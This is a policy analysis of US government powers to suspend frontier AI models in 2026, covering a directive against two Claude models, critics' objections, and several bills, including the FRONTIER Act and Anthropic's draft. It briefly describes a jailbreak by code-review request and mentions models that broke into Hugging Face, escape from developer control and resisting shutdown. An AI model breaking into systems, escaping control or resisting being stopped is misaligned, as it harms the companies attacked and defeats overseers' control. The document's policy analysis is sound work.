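Officials used one of those powers ten days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited national security authorities in a 12 June letter ordering the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. In a guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in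 the use of export controls and suggested that companies might now need to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses.

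This account comes from a company defending its product, and officials may have known more than they told the company. If the account is accurate, the government had shown that Fable had some capability, but not that it helped intruders more than existing tools did. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier releases. That seems right, since Anthropic also conceded that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably impossible at present.

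On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The request was not an order, but OpenAI had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a developer that displeased the government.

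The restrictions ended within a few weeks. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it.

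Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the directive in court. Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from the usual rules for reviewing agency decisions, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic did better in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after they disagreed about military uses of its models. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin suspended the label in March, finding that the government appeared to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes a later ruling that struck down the blacklisting. Those rulings don't establish that the export controls were also retaliation. Lin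 could test the Pentagon's motives against its records and officials' public statements, but nobody outside the government has comparable material on the June directive.

### What the critics objected to

Critics with very different politics made similar complaints. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the process might be worse than an "FDA for AI". Londoño also opposes formal pre-approval, but argued that an agency created by Congress would have to give public reasons based on specific risks and hear appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the White House. Fable returned with tighter guardrails that more often sent requests to a weaker model, and the public never learned why it had been too dangerous or why it was now safe enough.

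The Center for American Progress, on the centre-left, called the result a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only. It worried most about favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could let his own party's national committee use the newest model before an election and keep it from the other party, or approve a model from a company his family had invested in while blocking a competitor's. The Center also saw a stark contradiction between the June order's disclaimer and the export controls. The two are legally compatible, because the controls rested on a different power. The criticism describes developers' situation more fairly, since after 12 June they could not safely assume that a release was permitted unless someone justified stopping it.

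Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* is a late June essay by Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan. It opens with a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's official or unofficial views, which implies a tie to one of the companies affected. Ball argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, so officials would refuse every request until they had a standard. He also objected to delay because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and because they need experience with large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards.

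Ball's first point is the most serious. A developer can't meet a burden if nobody has decided what would meet it, and even a voluntary process then works like a ban. The clearances a few weeks later suggest that officials could be satisfied, but outsiders can't tell how. The point about real users supports hosted release with good monitoring, but not the release of open weights.

None of the three critics denied that the state may need to act. Ball thought the security concerns were entirely legitimate. The Center for American Progress granted that the action against Mythos may also have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Londoño wanted Congress to create a process for responding to real dangers.

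### Acting on evidence that nobody else can see

The administration could have had a good reason for its silence. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group has found a way around a hosted model's safeguards and plans to use the model against hospitals. Publishing the evidence would teach the method to other intruders and reveal how the agency was watching the group. Holding a hearing before shutting off the model would give the group several more days to act. If the agency was wrong, the developer could switch the model back on.

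A short suspension can therefore be worthwhile on slight evidence. Suppose the medical model brings $1 billion of benefits a year. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, and a suspension of that length would cost:

$1 billion × 19/365 ≈ $52 million

If a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than about 0.05 percentage points. Officials could reasonably believe that it would lower the probability that much, even if they couldn't prove it. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, so its suspension probably cost far more than this calculation assumes, and the required reduction would be proportionally larger.

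This is a strong argument for acting quickly but a weaker one for keeping the evidence secret. Officials can show classified evidence to a judge, a few members of Congress, or cleared staff at the developer. The developer's staff need it most because they have to fix the flaw, and once they have fixed it, there is less reason to keep the method secret. Sometimes the government does not need secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court relied only on the public record to uphold a law forcing the sale of TikTok, although the government had also filed classified evidence.

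The argument also gets weaker as a suspension continues. A legislature that accepts the argument should let officials act quickly on a reasonable suspicion, then require better evidence for each extension.

### Emergency orders with a time limit

Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a bill of roughly this kind on 23 July, the date that Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, gives. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the emergency power in this FRONTIER Act would work:

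1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.
3. The developer may ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. It can then go to the federal court in Washington, D.C.
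4. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill, would make an order effective as soon as the developer receives it. The government would bear the burden of justifying the order, but the model would stay off while it tried to do so. The June suspension would have fit well within a provisional order, but Anthropic would have received the basis for the order in writing, along with the conditions for getting its models back. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, though an administration might still cite other grounds, such as espionage.

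The standard is less satisfactory than the procedure. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, "material" risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition does not give a probability, so one official could treat a 0.2 per cent chance as material and another could require 3 per cent. The largest developers would also have to hire independent evaluators, who would apply a different test by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is close to comparing p × H with B. A model could pass the evaluators' test and still be subject to an emergency order, because the definition of catastrophic risk does not take benefits into account.

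The single-incident rule could also exclude attacks that together kill thousands of people. If a model helped hundreds of intruders attack hundreds of hospitals, and each attack killed ten people, no single attack would reach 50 deaths. Unless one of them also threatened $1 billion of damage, the secretary could issue an order only by treating all the attacks as one incident.

The bill counts help with weapons and cyberattacks only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's complaint that other models could find the same vulnerabilities would therefore be a proper defence, and the secretary would have to answer it.

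The bill would also place a burden on people harmed in a catastrophe. They could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The court in *Addington* chose that standard to protect a man whom the state wanted to confine indefinitely, whereas the bill would use it to protect a company that had wrongly declared a model safe. Evaluators might refuse the work without some protection, but removing victims' ordinary claims also needs a justification.

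The bill would also override state laws on frontier safety, including New York's. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI (2026) called the June discussion draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

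### Other bills

An older Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put more of the burden on developers. It would require them to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, they would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. This is a burden of production, because developers would have to cooperate with the tests but would not have to convince the department that the model is safe.

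In September, US senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean.

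WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two stricter proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. A developer could do this easily for a hosted model but not for copies of open weights on other people's machines, so the rule could amount to a ban on open frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright, whatever safety case a developer made.

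The scope of the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill depends on its definition. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among the bill's criteria the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to stop it. The ban might already cover the models that broke into Hugging Face if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it would target considerably more dangerous models if all were required.

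### Whether Anthropic has moved the burden

In an essay in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models, backed by a government power to block them. In its statement of 12 June, the company also asked for a power to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could address Ball's complaint that nobody knew the requirements, but it would not assign the burden. A legislature would still have to decide whether developers must prove before release that they meet the standards or the government must prove that they don't.

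In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require the government to show a foreseeable and imminent danger before blocking a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which draws on a report by Politico. The danger would have to involve damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and it would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so independently.

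| Measure | Who must show what | Standard | Before whom | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of 12 June | Developer: enough to satisfy officials | None published | The administration | Model suspended |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary: imminent catastrophic risk | A "material" risk | A hearing, then a federal court | Model suspended for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department: danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent | Federal judge | Model stays available |
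| Risk Evaluation Act | Developer: it has cooperated with federal testing | Full participation | Department of Energy | No deployment |
| Superintelligence ban | Nobody can justify release | Not applicable | Not applicable | No release |

The draft does not simply transfer the burden from developers to the government, because a power to block unsafe models already implies that the government must find a model unsafe. Developers would also keep part of the burden of production. They would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to periodic assessment by independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. But periodic assessment is a weaker requirement than testing every new model before release.

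The draft changes the other parts of the burden more. It replaces "unsafe" with an imminent danger above a high threshold, and has a judge decide instead of an agency. It also changes the default during a dispute. An agency with the power to block a model could keep it off the market while deciding, but under the draft people could keep using the model until Commerce persuaded the judge. These changes make it considerably harder to stop a release than a reader of Amodei's June proposal would expect.

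Anthropic can reply that it had asked for a fair statutory process before it wrote the draft, and that the events of June showed why one was necessary. On the evidence it described, Commerce would almost certainly have failed to get an order against Fable. Going to a judge need not cause much delay, because American courts can grant temporary orders within hours. A company spokesperson told reporters that the draft was consistent with its existing policy framework.

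The threshold is harder to defend. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents caused catastrophic casualties or destruction on that scale. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Commerce could have obtained an order only by proving that something far worse was imminent, even if the same models were likely to break into more companies. Anthropic took similar figures from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a developer must plan for and report. Its draft instead uses them as a minimum for government action, which benefits the companies the government would be regulating, including Anthropic. Setting lower thresholds for short suspensions than for long ones would address most of Anthropic's concern about arbitrary orders.

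By early December, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the session starting in January, but Trump had said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took to mean that he would probably not sign new rules. Those powers include the export controls he used in June.
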